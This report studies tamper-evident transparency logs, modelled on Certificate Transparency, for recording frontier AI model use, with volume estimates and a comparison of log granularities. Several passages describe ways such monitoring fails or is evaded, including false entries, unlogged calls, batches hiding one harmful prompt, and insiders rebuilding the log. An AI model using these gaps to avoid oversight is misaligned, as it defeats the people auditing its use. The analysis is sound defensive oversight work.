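# Logging AI model use at scale: what counts as an entry, how much there is, and how to split the log

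## Transparency logs, and how a model query differs from a certificate

A transparency log is an append-only list of records whose operator keeps publishing short signed summaries of the whole list. Anyone who saved an old summary can check whether the operator has altered or removed a record since then. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which has taken in more than 17 billion website certificates since 2013. People working on AI security and governance now look to it as a template for recording who uses frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their day) and for what. The cryptography is easy to reuse, but deciding what a record should be is harder. A certificate is one small, finished, public document, while model use is a stream of private queries, agent runs that last for hours and batch jobs with thousands of requests.

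### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser opens a bank's website, it uses a certificate to check that the server belongs to the bank. A certificate is a small file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. It carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that checks that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs certificate logs, calls this system "a castle with 150 doors" because any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website. The system is therefore only as safe as its least secure authority.

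In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip*, the report on the security firm Fox-IT's investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first breach of the outer network to 17 June and the first successful rogue certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It had missed some, including one that covered the subdomains of google.com. For weeks an attacker used that certificate to intercept connections between Google and roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran, potentially exposing their traffic and passwords. Google caught the forgery because it used certificate pinning, which ties a site to the keys it is supposed to have. According to Cloudflare, that technique doesn't scale well to the rest of the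 web.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates but could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries in those files were therefore weak evidence, and a lack of them did not show that nothing had happened. The investigators also found serial numbers on several servers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Since nobody could tell the good certificates from the bad, the industry's rules required revoking every certificate from the affected authorities.

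Outsiders had no way to see which certificates DigiNotar was issuing, and once the intruder was inside, DigiNotar's own records were no use either.

### Who does what in Certificate Transparency

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes Google's answer, which is to put every certificate in a public log that its operator cannot edit without being detected. The system relies on four parties.

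The certificate authority still checks the applicant. Before issuing the certificate, it can send a near-final version, called a "precertificate", to one or more logs. The log operator replies with a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a fixed period (24 hours under Google Chrome's policy). Operators accept only certificates that trace back to a known authority, which keeps out spam and lets everyone see which authority issued each certificate.

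The browser then rejects any certificate that arrives without its timestamps. A typical policy requires timestamps from at least two independently run logs. Authorities therefore have to log the certificates they sell, or the major browsers will reject them.

A monitor downloads all the entries in a log and examines them. It checks that the operator has only added to the list, and it may watch for particular domains on their owners' behalf. An owner who learns of a certificate it never ordered can ask the authority to revoke it. The logs do not prevent rogue certificates by themselves, as Laurie and colleagues point out, and a rogue certificate with a valid timestamp works until somebody notices it. But under these rules the DigiNotar intruder would have had to publish the google.com certificate where Google could find it.

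### Hashes, trees and proofs

The summaries are built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, 32 bytes long with the standard function SHA-256, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. The log operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash remains. This top hash depends on every entry. The operator signs it along with the size of the log and the time, and the signed package is called a tree head.

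Eight entries are enough to see how this works. Real hashes are too long to compute on paper, so suppose that each entry's hash is a two-digit number, and that the hash of a left-hand and a right-hand number is the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right. (As security this toy rule is hopeless, because anyone could work it backwards. With SHA-256 nobody knows how to.)

```
top hash                     53
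                 83                      72
           76          65          38          94
hashes   14    62    35    80    27    51    93    45
entry     1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8
```

Suppose an auditor has a copy of entry 6 and wants to check whether it lies under the signed top hash, 53. The auditor hashes the entry and gets 51. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the neighbouring hashes on the way up: 27, 94 and 83. The entry's position in the list determines which hash goes on the left in each pair.

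1. 27 and 51 give 81 + 357 = 438, so 38.
2. 38 and 94 give 114 + 658 = 772, so 72.
3. 83 and 72 give 249 + 504 = 753, so 53.

The result matches the tree head, and the auditor didn't need to see the other seven entries. If the operator had changed entry 6 after signing, so that its hash became 58, the same steps would have given 87, then 19, then 82 instead of the signed 53, and the auditor would have noticed the change.

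A consistency proof compares two tree heads. Suppose the log had only six entries yesterday, and its tree joined 83 directly to 38 to give a top hash of 15. To show that today's log only adds to yesterday's, the operator provides 83, 38 and 94. The auditor computes yesterday's top hash, 15, from 83 and 38, and today's, 53, from all three. Both calculations use the same hashes for the first six entries, so those entries have not changed.

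Real logs also put one marker byte in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off an inner node of the tree as an entry.

A dishonest operator could still keep two separate trees and show them to different people. Each tree would pass every test above. To catch this, Laurie and colleagues' design has everyone who receives tree heads compare them, because two conflicting heads signed by the same operator prove misconduct. A company that sent its tree heads only to one friendly auditor would lose most of this protection.

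### What the log cannot vouch for

This arithmetic shows that a record has not changed since the operator signed it. It does not show that the record was true when it went in, or that the operator recorded everything that happened. If DigiNotar's intruder had logged the google.com certificate, it would have been a valid entry. Transparency.dev, a project that builds log software, writes in its explainer *Transparency Logs* that "Lies can also be recorded in logs". The explainer separates three checks on the operator (the entry is there, the log only grows, everyone sees the same log) from a fourth, on whether the entries show any wrongdoing. People often do some of the first three and think they have finished.

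*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, lists as a common misconception the belief that recording a model's inputs and outputs on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A permanent record that model X received query Y and returned Z does little to show that anyone should rely on Z. Stronger proof is possible, but it takes secure hardware or cryptography that requires a lot of computation. Without such proof, an operator can log a harmless query in place of the real one, and the tree will preserve the false entry.

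### Why log access to frontier models at all

The argument for doing it anyway is that insiders could misuse AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few company executives or government officials could seize power if they had sole access to AI that was far better than everyone else's at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Companies will probably restrict access to their most dangerous models, even among their own staff, but the restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access on the grounds that monitoring slows work down or creates legal liability. Outsiders might not know that the model exists. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

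Forethought recommends that companies log and review internal use for signs that someone tried to get round security or build a secret loyalty into a model. For guardrail-free models, companies could either limit access to interfaces that log and monitor use or require several people's permission. Reviewers should look for patterns across many sessions and consider each user's role and duties, since some misuse can't be detected from any single conversation. For high-stakes uses such as military work and AI research, trusted outsiders should learn who is using the systems, for what, and with how much computing power, and the public should get a redacted version. Where a company keeps a powerful capability to itself, several trusted parties should receive the logs and transcripts.

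Forethought proposes hashing a model's weights after training, saving the hash in several safe places, and checking regularly that the weights still match it. It never asks for a public hash tree of model use, or for a log that its own operator cannot rewrite undetected. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI systems by Banerjee and Aarne, comes a little closer. It calls for "tamper-proof logging" and insider-threat programmes at AI developers, and warns that executives may have influence over internal reviews, but it is mainly concerned with changes to models and training data rather than the queries people send. *Right to History* (2026) applies the Certificate Transparency design to AI, for a record of the actions that agents take on a computer's operating system.

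An ordinary log is weak against this kind of insider because the staff who maintain it may report to that person. Giving copies to outsiders helps, since an executive can't edit a file on an auditor's disk, but the auditor must then hold every record, including some of the company's most sensitive prompts. A tree head is tiny and reveals little beyond the number of entries. The company could send one every minute to auditors, legislators and even competitors while keeping the records in-house. In a later investigation, the company would have to produce records that matched the tree heads, and a gap would show.

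It is hard to say how much this would deter anyone. Someone who succeeds in seizing a country has little to fear from a later audit, so the log is most useful if somebody reads the records early. But Forethought thinks many potential abusers would be opportunists who act only if they happen to get an easy opening, and a record they can't quietly erase makes the opening less easy.

### A certificate and a query compared

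Certificates are easy to log partly because they are finished. Once the authority has signed one, any change breaks the signature, so the log operator can hash it once and never return to it. A query has no such moment. The reply streams out over seconds or minutes, the user writes again, and an agent may call the model hundreds of times in an afternoon, with each call depending on what the last one turned up. An operator who writes the entry at the start can't include the output. One who waits until the end has nothing to show for a run that crashed, or that somebody killed on purpose. (Certificate authorities have a mild form of this problem and get round it with the precertificate, which the rules treat as a binding statement of intent.)

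Certificates are small, typically a kilobyte or two, so a log can publish them whole, whereas a prompt may be a single line or an entire codebase. Model calls can also be far more frequent. A service handling 2.5 billion a day would need only a week to match the 17 billion certificates logged since 2013.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than size. A web server sends its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it usually reveals very little, although companies sometimes expose the names of internal machines this way. Laurie and colleagues could therefore forbid log operators to put conditions on access to the data. Prompts contain medical histories, source code and unreleased products, and in the insider case perhaps the most secret research a company does. A public log could contain hashes of the prompts instead. But monitors catch bad certificates by reading them, and a hash doesn't reveal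 what a prompt says, so someone with access to the originals would still have to review them.

A certificate is easier than a model query to trace to its owner. Every certificate has a serial number and lists its issuer and domain, so Google can pick out the entries for google.com and check them against the certificates it ordered. This matters because, as transparency.dev notes, only the domain owner can tell whether a certificate is legitimate. A query doesn't identify the person responsible for it. The account behind it may belong to a whole team, or to an agent that another agent started, so the operator has to attach a name and outsiders have to trust that it is right. The person who typed the query knows best what it was for, but reviewers can't rely on that person's explanation if they are the suspect. Forethought suggests reviewing logs against people's official duties, which is another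 way to work out what a query was for.

Certificates also expire. The maximum lifetime from 2020 was 398 days, the industry's rule-making body later took up a plan to reduce it to 47 days by March 2029, and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt has announced certificates that last only six days. Browsers reject expired certificates, so their log entries matter much less, and operators can split logs by expiry date and retire the old parts. Model queries have no expiry date, and investigators might want the evidence years later if, for example, an insider used one model to plant a hidden loyalty in the next. Somebody therefore has to choose a retention period, and a patient abuser can wait until it ends.

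The most awkward difference is that nothing rejects an unlogged model answer the way a browser rejects an unlogged certificate. On the web, logging and use are becoming more closely tied, and *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that builds public logging into the certificate itself. A model's answer, by contrast, is just as useful to the user whether or not the query was logged. A company could set up its servers to withhold each answer until the log returns a receipt, but the company controls the servers, and the insiders of most concern may control the company. An auditor would therefore need something outside the log to compare it with. One candidate is the data on computing power that Forethought wants companies to share, since a large volume of unlogged use would leave computing time that no entry accounts for.

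## How many records model use would produce

Certificate logs are a useful comparison for a log of model use because operators already run them at scale and Cloudflare publishes their volumes on Radar, its public dashboard of internet activity. Cloudflare (2025) defines a log's growth rate as the average number of certificates added per hour over the past seven days. The rate during short bursts can be well above that average.

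### What a busy certificate log takes in

Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* showed 428,477 new entries an hour, or 119 a second, though the page is live and its figures change. Sectigo is a certificate authority that also runs logs. Tiger2026h2 is a shard, meaning a separate log for the records of one period or class, and it takes certificates that expire in the second half of 2026. Cloudflare showed a higher rate for its own Nimbus2026 log, which covers the whole year, and a lower one in *Certificate Transparency for Google 'ParcelYard2026h2' log*.

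| Log | Entries an hour | Entries a second | Entries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ParcelYard2026h2 | 289,831 | 81 | not given |
| Sectigo Tiger2026h2 | 428,477 | 119 | 1.54 billion |
| Cloudflare Nimbus2026 | 610,214 | 170 | 5.51 billion |

Tiger2026h2 was growing by about 10 million entries a day. At that pace, the log would take five months to reach the 1.54 billion entries it held.

No single log holds every certificate. Tiger2026h2 held a little over half of the certificates in its range and lacked another 1.29 billion that it could have accepted. One reason is that authorities choose where to send their certificates. Valsorda (2026) tracked those choices in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* by counting the signed timestamps inside certificates. Let's Encrypt appeared to be the only authority that spread its certificates evenly over the available logs. Sectigo used Google's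 Argon and its own Tiger, while GoDaddy used Argon, Nimbus and two logs run by DigiCert. A log can therefore be busy simply because a few large authorities choose it.

### Counting one certificate several times

Growth rates measure entries, and one certificate usually produces several. Many authorities collect timestamps from two or more logs and submit the finished certificate as well as the precertificate. People also copy certificates from one log into another. A certificate submitted to two logs in both forms produces four entries. Valsorda therefore considers the timestamps a better guide than growth rates to which logs the authorities use.

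Certificate authorities differ widely in what they submit. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), an analysis of Radar data by the software-detection company TechnologyChecker, lists 823.8 million precertificate records from Amazon for September 2026 and only 9.7 million final ones. Let's Encrypt accounted for 79% of that month's final certificates but less than 16% of the precertificates.

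The numbers also depend on how much of the logs Cloudflare reads. Between July and August 2026, the records on Radar rose by 55%, from 4.79 billion to 7.42 billion. Precertificates more than doubled, while final certificates rose by only 19%. TechnologyChecker concluded that Cloudflare had started to pick up more of the precertificates that certificate authorities were already logging. Over the whole third quarter, there were 9.58 billion final certificates, compared with 9.52 billion a year earlier, so the August jump did not reflect similar growth in the web.

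Radar showed about 18 billion records for that quarter. That is more than the 17 billion certificates in the usual all-time count, so the two totals must count different things. The quarterly figure probably counts a certificate again for each log that holds it, and the all-time count may also be out of date. This is consistent with the Nimbus2026 page, where the certificates the log holds and those it lacks total only about 9 billion for a whole year of expiry dates. If the quarterly figure does include these repeats, it is a reasonable measure of the logs' combined work. It comes to roughly 2,260 entries a second, about what thirteen logs as busy as Nimbus2026 would take in.

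Some real growth is coming because shorter lifetimes mean more certificates per website. A site that replaces its certificate every 90 days needs about four a year, while one that replaces it every six days needs about 61. In TechnologyChecker's data, records of final certificates valid for a week or less rose from 2.1 million to 150.8 million in a year, but were still under 2% of the total.

Duplication could also make a log of model use grow. An operator might write one entry when a call starts and another when it ends, so that a call that crashes is still recorded, and might send both entries to two independent logs. Each completed call would then produce four entries.

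### Messages, calls, tokens and sessions

Companies report model use in different units. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word. A call is one request to a model and the model's answer. Software usually makes calls through an API, the interface a company offers to other people's programs. A message is what a person types into an app such as ChatGPT, and the app may need several calls to answer it, for instance one to decide on a web search and another to read the results. A session is a series of calls that share a context, such as a conversation or one run of an agent.

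Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent opens files, runs the tests, changes a line and runs the tests again, calling the model at each step, and finishes after 50 calls. The programmer has sent one message and started one session, but the model may have processed 2.5 million tokens. A count of messages would give this job the same weight as a request for a cake recipe. It would reflect batch jobs even less accurately, because a program can submit thousands of requests without a person typing anything.

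The best-known figure for ChatGPT use is about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, from more than 700 million weekly users. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives this figure in its summary of an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. The analysis left out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in.

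Programming made up 4.2% of those messages, or about 105 million a day. If each had started a 50-call agent run (surely most didn't in 2025), programming alone would have produced 5.25 billion calls a day, more than twice the number of messages of all kinds.

The 2.5 billion figure is also getting old. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users in August 2026 but gave no daily message total. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026), a marketing site's running tally, still lists 2.5 billion as the latest official figure.

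The 2025 numbers work out at about 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user, so a billion weekly users at the same rate would send about 3.6 billion a day. The true figure may be higher, because people seem to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Applying that increase to everyone would give about 5.4 billion a day, which is probably too high, since many of the 2025 users were already past their first six months.

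Google reports model use in tokens. The *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, puts customers' direct use of its APIs at more than 16 billion tokens a minute. An Alphabet investor presentation soon afterwards gives about 19 billion, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives about 22 billion. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives nearly 32 billion by October, so the figure had roughly doubled in six months.

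API traffic is only part of what Google's models process. In the same presentation, Alphabet reported a total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its services. That is about 74 billion a minute, nearly four times the API traffic at the time.

### From tokens to calls

Google's APIs process 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. Dividing by the average number of tokens per call gives the number of calls, but that average is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

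| Assumed tokens per call | A call of about this length | Calls a day | Calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | a question with a short answer | 46 billion | 533,000 |
| 10,000 | a question about a long report | 4.6 billion | 53,000 |
| 100,000 | a late step in a long agent run | 460 million | 5,300 |

Even the lowest rate is 45 times that of Tiger2026h2, and the highest is nearly 4,500 times. At one call per message, the traffic would match ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day if the average call were about 18,400 tokens long. That average is quite possible for a mix of short chats and agent runs, but the token count does not confirm it.

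Agents make the average call longer because a model does not remember one call when it handles the next. The agent's software normally supplies the whole history each time: the instructions, the files it has opened, the test results and the model's own earlier answers. In the bug-fixing example, suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens of new text. The first call then processes 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the fiftieth 100,000. If a session has n calls and each adds a tokens, the total is

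a + 2a + 3a + … + na = a × n(n + 1) / 2

With a = 2,000 and n = 50, this comes to 2.55 million tokens. The session contains only 100,000 tokens of distinct text, so the total counts each token 25.5 times on average. Doubling the number of calls to 100 would roughly quadruple the total, to 10.1 million tokens.

If all of Google's API traffic came from 50-call sessions like this one, the 46 trillion tokens a day would amount to about 900 million calls and 18 million sessions. Real agents often summarise or drop old history, which slows the growth in tokens per call, and many API customers don't run agents at all. Even so, rising token counts are poor evidence of how fast a log would grow. Google's API traffic doubled between April and October 2026, but if customers were moving from short requests to long agent runs in those months, the number of calls may have risen much less, or even fallen.

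### Two example workloads

Because the totals are so uncertain, using two fixed workloads makes the design choices easier to compare. The whole-service case is a consumer service about the size of ChatGPT in mid-2025, assuming one call per message and 10 calls per session.

- 2.5 billion calls a day ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 28,900 calls a second
- 2.5 billion × 365 = about 912 billion calls a year
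- 2.5 billion ÷ 10 = 250 million sessions a day, or about 91 billion a year

This is probably a low estimate for ChatGPT by late 2026, because it has more users and because agents and web searches require additional calls.

The staff-access case covers only people inside an AI company, the group that most worries people who write about AI-enabled coups. For illustration, it assumes 5,000 insiders who each start 20 sessions a day, with 50 calls in each session.

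- 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 sessions a day, or 36.5 million a year
- 100,000 × 50 = 5 million calls a day, or about 1.8 billion a year
- 5 million ÷ 86,400 = about 58 calls a second

Here is how the two cases compare with certificate logs, taking one entry per call or one per session and holding the certificate rates steady for a year:

| Workload | Entries a second | Entries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access, one entry per session | 1.2 | 36.5 million |
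| Staff access, one entry per call | 58 | 1.8 billion |
| Tiger2026h2 | 119 | 3.8 billion |
| All certificate logs on Radar | 2,260 | 71 billion |
| Whole service, one entry per session | 2,900 | 91 billion |
| Whole service, one entry per call | 28,900 | 912 billion |

Logging every call in the staff-access case would take about as much work as running one busy certificate log. The rate is half that of Tiger2026h2, and a year of calls would produce slightly more entries than the 1.54 billion Tiger2026h2 already held. The comparison also holds under less favorable assumptions. If the staff made all their calls within the same eight hours, the rate would be 174 a second during those hours, close to the average for Nimbus2026. If the operator wrote separate entries for the start and end of each call, the daily average would be 116 a second, almost exactly the rate of Tiger2026h2.

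At one entry per call, the whole-service case produces 243 times as many entries as Tiger2026h2 and 170 times as many as Nimbus2026. Its rate is about 13 times that of all the certificate logs on Radar combined. Many separate operators share the load of those logs, whereas a single company would have to store the entries for all of its own calls.

### Staff who run agents all day

The weakest assumption in the staff-access case is the amount of work each insider gives to agents. Published evidence on internal use doesn't settle it. OpenAI has said that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic, with most of the remainder coming from bespoke or local setups. That suggests a large company can pass nearly all such traffic through a monitoring system, but a percentage does not reveal how many calls there are. (In the staff-access case, the missing 0.1% would still be 5,000 calls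 a day.)

With the same 5,000 insiders, the totals vary widely depending on how they work. The last column assumes 50,000 tokens per call, close to the average in the bug-fixing example.

| Sessions per insider per day | Calls per session | Sessions a second | Calls a second | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1.2 | 58 | 0.17 billion |
| 20 | 500 | 1.2 | 579 | 1.7 billion |
| 100 | 500 | 5.8 | 2,900 | 8.7 billion |
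| 100 | 5,000 | 5.8 | 28,900 | 87 billion |

With 500 calls per session instead of 50, the staff log would grow faster than any single certificate log in the comparison, at about five times the rate of Tiger2026h2. If each insider also started 100 sessions a day, it would grow faster than all the certificate logs on Radar combined.

With 5,000 calls in each of those sessions, 5,000 people would produce as many calls as the entire consumer service. Each person would make half a million calls a day, which would take 100 agents running around the clock, each making a call every 17 seconds. Computing power is a more likely limit than the number of agents. The staff would use 87 billion tokens a minute, nearly three times the rate for all of Google's API customers in October 2026. The versions with 500 calls per session look easier to reach, at about 5% and 27% of that API traffic.

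The number of sessions rises only from 1.2 to 5.8 a second while the number of calls rises 500-fold, because a longer agent run adds calls without adding a session. This gap shrinks when agents start other agents and the operator counts each agent's run as a separate session. If the first agent hands work to 20 helpers, for example, one request from an employee produces 21 sessions.

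## What one entry stands for: a query, a session, a batch or a grant of access

A log's operator has to choose its granularity, meaning how much model use one entry covers. This choice affects the log's size and determines how much an investigator can learn before asking to read anyone's prompts.

An entry could stand for any of five things:

- A tool action is one operation that an agent's software carries out outside the model, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email.
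- A model call is one request to a model and whatever comes back, including an error or half an answer.
- A session opens with a call that has no earlier history and includes every later call that builds on it, directly or through a summary. It ends when the user or the agent's software closes it, or when it reaches a time limit.
- A batch job is a file of independent requests that a customer submits together and collects later.
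- A grant of access is a decision that a named person or team may use a named model for a stated purpose until a stated date.

Suppose a company gives an engineer access to an unreleased model for the month of March so that she can test the company's defences against hackers. In April a colleague discovers that someone changed a file of training code at 2 a.m. on 14 March. The investigator has the log but no permission yet to read prompts. Here is what each kind of log could answer, assuming that entries carry the user's name, the time and (where a model ran) a token count:

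| Question | Tool action | Model call | Session | Batch job | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did she have permission to use the model? | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Was she using it at 2 a.m.? | only if her agent was using tools | yes | whether a session was open | whether a batch was running | no |
| How much did she use it that night? | no | yes | total per session | total per batch | no |
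| Did her agent change the file? | yes | no | no | no | no |
| What did she ask the model to do? | no | no | no | no | no |

The last question always requires the underlying text, and the investigator can use the log only to confirm that nobody has altered that text since. The other units differ in how much of the text the investigator has to read. A session entry might show 400 calls between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., and only the transcript would show which of them, if any, concerned the training code. Entries for single calls would narrow the search to the few minutes around 2 a.m. An entry for the tool action would identify the file, but the investigator would still need the transcript to tell whether the engineer wanted the change or the agent misread her instructions. With a grant, the investigator needs the text to judge whether she kept to the stated purpose.

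Tool actions and model calls don't match one to one, because a model can request several actions in one answer, or none. Someone who asks a model how to make a nerve agent and reads the reply produces no tool action. A customer's agent may also run its tools on the customer's computer, in which case the AI company sees only the results sent back in the next call.

### Recording actions and permissions

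*Right to History* proposes one entry per tool action. Its prototype, PunkGo, is a program for personal computers that controls what goes into the log. An agent submits each action as one of four types (observe, create, mutate or execute), and PunkGo checks it against the agent's permissions before writing the entry. For a command, the entry includes the exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded, and hashes of the input and output.

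The agent runs the command itself and then reports what it did. PunkGo checks the form of the report but not its truth. It also keeps refused actions out of the log. In a test with 20 actions, only the 15 permitted ones produced entries. An investigator looking into an insider might care most about the five forbidden ones. In the paper's sequence of steps, PunkGo refuses a forbidden action before deducting anything from the agent's energy budget. This conflicts with the paper's argument that agents can't probe for weaknesses indefinitely because every attempt uses up part of that budget. The paper mentions logging refusals as an optional extension, which a company would surely want.

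On a desktop computer, PunkGo recorded about 400 actions a second, well above the 58 a second in the staff-access case if each call leads to one action. However, the prototype reloads all the hashes in its tree for every new entry, which made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. The staff would reach that number in 29 minutes. The paper suggests loading only the hashes that each proof needs.

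A harder problem for an AI company is that anyone with full control of the machine can stop PunkGo and rebuild the whole tree. The paper leaves this attacker out of scope, which is reasonable for a personal computer, where the attacker would usually be the owner. At an AI company, the attacker could be an insider, such as a system administrator acting on an executive's orders.

PunkGo also has a kind of grant called an envelope, a temporary permission with an issuer, a budget and a list of allowed targets and actions. An agent can pass part of its envelope to another agent, but no more than it has left. An envelope can also require a person to approve certain actions. Each approved action then produces three entries: the request, the decision and the result.

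Permissions matter even more in the design proposed in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The log records training runs, evaluations, deployments, changes of settings and incidents over a model's life. People also record approvals and "risk waivers", which allow a departure from a normal control for a limited time or scope. Each decision includes the name of the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions. If a chief executive demanded unmonitored access to a model, an investigator would look for the waiver.

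In one example, a bank's AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the log to establish which model version was running that day, with which prompt template, and who had approved it. It would still have to examine the conversation and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

A log of grants would be very small. If each of the 5,000 insiders renewed access to three models every month, the log would gain 180,000 entries a year, about one for every 200 sessions. Its usefulness depends on how narrow the grants are. A grant for "research, all models, until further notice" would permit almost anything, so the investigator in the example could not use it to show that the engineer had done something wrong.

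### Recording calls and sessions

Ojewale and colleagues' software can also log individual calls, with one entry for the request and another for the response. These entries record a hash of each and the response time, while the full text stays in a more restricted store. They warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, and that auditors will need tools to summarise and search them. With two entries per call, the whole-service case would produce 5 billion entries a day.

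Software engineers already collect similar data to find faults, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry sets common formats for it. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Spans can contain other spans, and a complete set of them is a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations for creating an agent, invoking it, running a tool and chatting with a model. In the bug-fixing example from the previous section, one span for the agent would contain 50 spans for its model calls and perhaps as many for its tools. An engineer can therefore look at the whole run or a single step, and an investigator would want to do the same.

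The format suits debugging better than evidence, though. Engineers often keep only a sample of their traces, and the conventions list the fields that should be available early enough to help decide which traces to keep. A log that kept one session in a hundred would leave out most of an insider's sessions. Prompts and answers are optional, token counts are recommended, and the session label is required only when the software has one. The conventions were also still in development in 2026. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.41 split the record for invoking an agent into one form for agents on a remote service and another for agents in the same program. A log that has to stay readable for ten years would need a more settled format, or at least the version number in every entry.

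### Batch jobs

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer batch processing at half the normal price to customers who can wait up to a day. The one-day limits are from OpenAI's *Batch API* (November 2026) and Anthropic's *Batch processing* (May 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in one batch | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Size of one batch | 200 MB | 256 MB |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 24 hours |
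| Choice of model | one per file | set for each request |
| Customer can fetch results for | 30 days by default | 29 days |

OpenAI also lets a customer create up to 2,000 batches an hour. At 50,000 requests each, that would be 100 million requests an hour, or 2.4 billion a day. One customer could in theory produce almost as many calls as the whole-service case while adding only 48,000 batch entries to the log. (A separate limit on queued tokens would probably stop this long before.)

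A batch entry could include the number of requests that succeeded, failed, expired or were cancelled, as Anthropic's counts do. But the prompts in a batch can be unrelated. If 49,999 prompts are for product descriptions and one is for help with a cyberattack, the entry looks the same as if all 50,000 were for product descriptions. Reading a few of the prompts would probably miss the attack. A session is easier to check by reading a small part of it, because the last call usually contains most of the earlier conversation.

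A batch needs a record of every request, either as 50,000 separate entries or as a smaller hash tree under a single entry. Each record should include the ID that the customer must give each request, because OpenAI can return results in a different order. Somebody also has to keep the text, because if the company relied on the customer's results file, an investigator who arrived after two months could have 50,000 hashes and nothing to compare them with.

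### Deciding where a session ends

Sessions often have no clear boundary, since somebody may resume a chat after three weeks. The user's software often sets the boundary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends filling in the conversation ID when the software has it readily available, and lets developers who manage their own history add one. This works well for debugging, but in a log meant to catch misuse, it would let a suspect put a year of work under one ID or use a new ID for every call. The company's servers should assign the session ID and keep the customer's label only as a hint.

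An agent that makes one call every 17 seconds makes about 5,000 calls in a day. By evening, its software may have summarised or dropped everything from the morning, so the first and last calls may share almost no text. Starting a new session whenever the software trims the history would produce fragments that nobody could interpret. It makes more sense to count all the calls the agent makes while working on the original instruction as one session.

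If an engineer's agent hands work to 20 helpers, no person started the helpers' sessions. Each helper's entry therefore needs the engineer's name and the ID of the session that started it. An ID shared by all 21 agents would show that they belonged together, but not which one started which. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes a similar problem in the AI software for Drupal, a system for building websites. The software gave a main agent and its sub-agents the same thread ID, with separate labels for a request and its parent. Every dashboard then had to reconstruct the groups from these undocumented labels.

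When a helper runs at a second company, the first company's log may contain nothing about what happened inside. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a signed pointer that identifies an entry in the second company's log without revealing its contents. An investigator could follow the pointer and ask the second company for the records.

Agents that exchange messages as equals don't form a family tree. One agent might find a password and post it to a shared channel, where a second agent picks it up and uses it an hour later. Neither session looks like a theft by itself. The operator could merge all the agents on a channel into one session, but a busy channel might never close, and its session would be too large to review. Keeping one session per agent is better, as long as the log also records each message when an agent posts it and when another reads it. The two records should contain the same message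 ID so an investigator can connect them. *Right to History* leaves collaboration between agents to future work.

A conversation can also fork. Suppose a user sends ten messages, goes back to edit the fourth, and then sends two more. At one call per message, the model has answered 13 times, but the screen shows only six of the user's messages (the first three, the new fourth and the two that followed). If the operator hashes what is on the screen at the end, the log misses seven calls, which may include the request the user wanted to hide. The log has to keep both branches, with each call linked to the one before it.

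For retries and cancellations, the log should similarly count every time the model ran. If a connection fails and the software sends the request again, the model may produce two different answers, and both belong in the log. So does an answer that a user stops halfway, because the user has still read the first half. After a customer cancels a batch, OpenAI allows up to ten minutes for requests already in progress to finish, and Anthropic's *Batches* also warns that some may still run to completion. When a batch at OpenAI runs out of time, the customer gets the finished answers and pays for them. Because a batch's final status doesn't show how many requests ran, its entry should give that number too.

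### Logging a session while it runs

If the operator writes an entry only when a session ends, an agent could spend 23 hours copying secret files before anything appeared in the log. The operator could also edit the transcript until the session ended, because no hash of it would exist yet.

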